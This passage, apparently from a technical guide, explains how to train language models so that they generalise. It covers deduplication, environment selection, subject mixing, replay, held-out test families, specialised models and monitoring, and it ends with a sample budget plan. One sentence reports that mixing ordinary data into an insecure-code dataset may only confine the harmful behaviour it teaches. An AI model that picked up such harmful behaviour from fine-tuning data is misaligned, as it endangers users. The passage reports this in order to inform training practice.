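Filtering out near-duplicates can remove useful examples. A filter that compares wording would treat the two sentences about Ann as near-duplicates, but a pair like that shows a model that "left" does not always mean subtraction. Two problems are safe to merge only if they have similar wording and need the same solution. The developer also needs to remove near-duplicates before dividing the data into training and test sets, since a copy of a training problem in the test set makes transfer look better than it is.

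For larger collections, Zhu and colleagues compare environments by the abilities an agent uses in them, because descriptions can differ when the skills are the same. They add environments one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{gain} = \lambda_1(\text{new abilities}) - \lambda_2(\text{redundancy}) - \lambda_3(\text{conflict}).$$

Redundancy is how similar the new environment is to its closest match already in the set. Conflict is high if training on the new environment would push the weights in the opposite direction from training on one of the others. The $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. The method chose 30 of the 200 environments, and those 30 covered all 72 core abilities that the team had defined with help from a language model. Zhu and colleagues report that training on such a subset can work better than training on the full collection.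 Their result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from removing redundancy and how much from avoiding conflict.

### Mixing subjects

Training on one subject often helps only with similar subjects. For example, RL on mathematics improved performance in coding but not in law or medicine. Developers can include every subject the model will need, but then one model has to learn them all.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment and compared their average score with that of one model trained on all of them. They did this twice with the same tasks, once with the situation described in text and once with it shown in images. Training one model on all the environments lowered the average from 70.4 to 69.5 with text and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images. The rules of the tasks were the same in both versions, so contradictions between the rules can't explain the larger drop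 with images. In the image version, the weight changes for different environments opposed one another more often, perhaps because the model was also still learning to interpret the images.

Mixing can also help with a subject that the training leaves out. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares RL on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with RL on 20,000 generated problems of four kinds. The model trained on the generated problems did better on mathematics and solved a larger share of programming problems at least once in ten attempts. However, the two sets differed in source as well as variety, so the mixture may not explain all of the improvement.

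If one subject matters much more than the rest, a developer can train one model on that subject alone and another on the mixture, for the same number of steps. Comparing the two models on the main subject shows how much the mixture reduces performance on it. If the reduction is large, the developer could leave out the subject that conflicts most with the main one.

### Replaying earlier data

Replay is a precaution against losing or hiding abilities that the new data leave out, and it needs few examples. In Sheikh's mild instruction stage, replaying two examples in every 32 prevented most of the extra damage. In a run of 16,000 examples, that share would take 1,000 away from the new task. A larger share might protect more but would leave fewer examples for the new task, and Sheikh's result doesn't show which share is best.

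The range of the replayed data probably matters as much as the number of examples. Palit and colleagues saw recall collapse for the group of old facts that didn't overlap with the new ones, which suggests replaying some examples of every ability worth keeping instead of taking them all from one convenient source.

A company without access to the original data can have the unmodified model answer a wide range of prompts and mix those answers into the new training data. The answers may not cover everything the original data covered, but they should at least resemble what the model did before.

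Replay can also give false reassurance. If the new data teach harmful behaviour, adding good data may only limit where that behaviour appears, as happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into a dataset of insecure code.

### Testing for transfer

To test whether training transfers to new kinds of problems, the developer has to keep whole families of tasks out of training. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that generate problems and check the answers. They set aside 50 for testing, with 50 problems from each, and trained on up to 256 of the others. Performance on the unseen environments improved as they added training environments.

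The choice of task families determines whether a test measures near or distant transfer. Stojanovski and colleagues also held out a single task within each category of puzzle. After RL on other algebra tasks, accuracy on the held-out algebra task rose from 5.0% to 16.7%. In the cognition category, it rose only from 40.3% to 42.3%. These tests measure fairly near transfer, and each run used only 50 problems.

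When a model fails on a new family of problems, the cause may be unclear because the subject, wording and difficulty have often all changed. Changing one feature of a familiar problem narrows down the cause. Stojanovski and colleagues' generators make this easier because they have separate settings for difficulty, structure and style.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a drop in accuracy suggests |
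|---|---|---|
| Names, wording or order of facts | Solution and answer | The model relies on surface cues |
| One detail that changes the answer | Nearly all the wording | The model overlooks that detail |
| Length or size | Rule | The rule holds only for familiar sizes, or small errors add up |
| Required form of the answer | Problem | The model may know the answer but give it in the wrong form |

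Every test should also be run on the model from before training. A changed problem may be harder than the original, so only comparing scores from before and after training shows whether training helped.

Problems from the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of families limits how precise a test can be. If the gain varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of about 2.8 points with 50 families and about 7 points with 8, no matter how many problems each family contains. An average can also hide large differences. In Nishat and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-1.7B did well on roughly 50 of 191 familiar rules and scored close to zero on many others.

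Developers also need separate families for choosing between saved versions of a model. Qwen3-1.7B's score on the original ARC puzzles varied between 0.25% and 3.5% during training, without rising steadily. The highest score would be partly luck, so reporting it as the result would overstate the model's performance.

If the model will receive more training later, the developer needs to repeat the test after that stage, because damage like that to Sheikh's drilled model appears only then. If the later data are not yet available, the developer can briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on general instructions and test the copy.

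### When a specialised model is the better choice

Some systems don't need to transfer to new situations. A model that extracts totals from one company's invoices may process the same form for years, and a model specialised for that job can be smaller and cheaper than a general one. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, models trained on a narrow range of tasks beat ordinary least squares within that range when the prompt contained few examples, because they had already learned roughly which answers were likely.

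Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, argue for deliberately building narrowly specialised models, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They conjecture that, for a given computing budget, a model's reliability multiplied by the breadth of its subjects can't exceed a certain limit. But breadth doesn't always reduce reliability, because learning one task can improve performance on related ones.

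Their example is a model with 37.5 million weights that they trained only on the analysis of loaded beams. Its answers were always correctly structured, and its perplexity was 1.08, close to the minimum of 1. But a correctly structured answer can contain wrong numbers, and a model with low average perplexity can still make a few serious errors. The method also trains the model on the output of physical or mathematical programs that engineers have already validated, so a developer needs a reason to use the model instead of the program, such as speed or the ability to take questions in ordinary language.

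Specialisation is easiest to justify when the inputs are stable, the task has a fixed definition and someone can check the answers. It is harder to justify if users can type anything or the developer expects to train the model further.

#### What to monitor

A specialised model can be very confident about an unfamiliar task. In the example with slopes, the specialist assigned slope 3 $e^{48}$ times the probability of slope 1, although both were wrong. Confidence only measures how an answer compares with the others available to the model, so we also need to check the fit to see whether any of them is good. Here the fit was poor, because slope 3 missed each example by 2, four times the standard deviation of the noise.

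Language models have no equally simple measure of fit, but the system around them can compare each input with the training data on format, length, source and vocabulary, and send unusual ones to a person or a general model. This will miss inputs that look normal but need a different rule, so someone should also check a random sample of ordinary answers. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That estimate holds only while the model and the kinds of input stay the same, so a new invoice form or another round of fine-tuning requires a new sample.

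### A plan for 500 problems

Suppose a developer has 500 good reasoning problems with checkable answers, and a model that already solves about half of them. The training budget is 640 weight updates with 32 examples each, not counting the compute needed to generate answers. The developer wants the model to improve on similar problems and on related ones that the data don't contain. The numbers below are only one reasonable way to divide the budget.

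| Use of the budget | Updates | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two pilot runs | 100 | 3,200 |
| Main run | 500 | 16,000 |
| Trial of later training | 40 | 1,280 |

The developer first removes near-duplicates and sorts the remaining problems into families by the steps they require. Suppose this leaves 450 problems in 36 families. Eight whole families, with about 100 problems, become the final test, and four more, with about 50, are used to choose between versions of the model. This leaves a third fewer problems for training, but without the held-out families the developer could not tell whether the model had learned anything beyond the training families.

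That leaves 300 problems for training. The developer adds about 900 more by combining existing problems, changing their size, and making small changes that alter the answer. A program or a person checks each one. The starting model then attempts all 1,200, and the developer keeps up to about 15 different correct solutions for each. A stronger model can supply a few for problems the starting model never solves, but these solutions should remain a small part of the data because unfamiliar answers tend to transfer less well.

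The main run has room for 16,000 examples. About 1,000 are replayed general data from a wide range of tasks. The other 15,000 are solutions, an average of 12.5 for each problem. If the developer had used only the 300 original problems with one solution each, each solution would have been repeated 50 times to fill those 15,000 places.

Before the main run, one pilot run trains on the 300 original problems and another on the full 1,200, both with varied solutions and for 50 updates. If the model trained on the larger set scores clearly worse on the four selection families, some of the new problems may be faulty or too hard. A small difference is weak evidence, because the runs are short and there are only four families.

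During the main run, the developer saves a version every 100 updates and picks the one that does best on the selection families without losing accuracy on familiar problems. The developer then runs the final test on that version and the starting model. The test includes the eight unseen families and familiar problems with one feature changed. The developer also trains copies of both models for 20 updates on ordinary instructions and repeats the test on them.

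If the chosen model improves on familiar families but not on new ones, the developer should next fund new kinds of problem, since more solutions to the old ones could make the model more specialised. If it improves on both but loses the gain after the later training, more varied solutions and replay during that later stage are the first things to try. If the product will only ever handle problems from the original 36 families, the developer can put the 150 reserved problems back into training, accept a specialised model and spend the savings on monitoring it.
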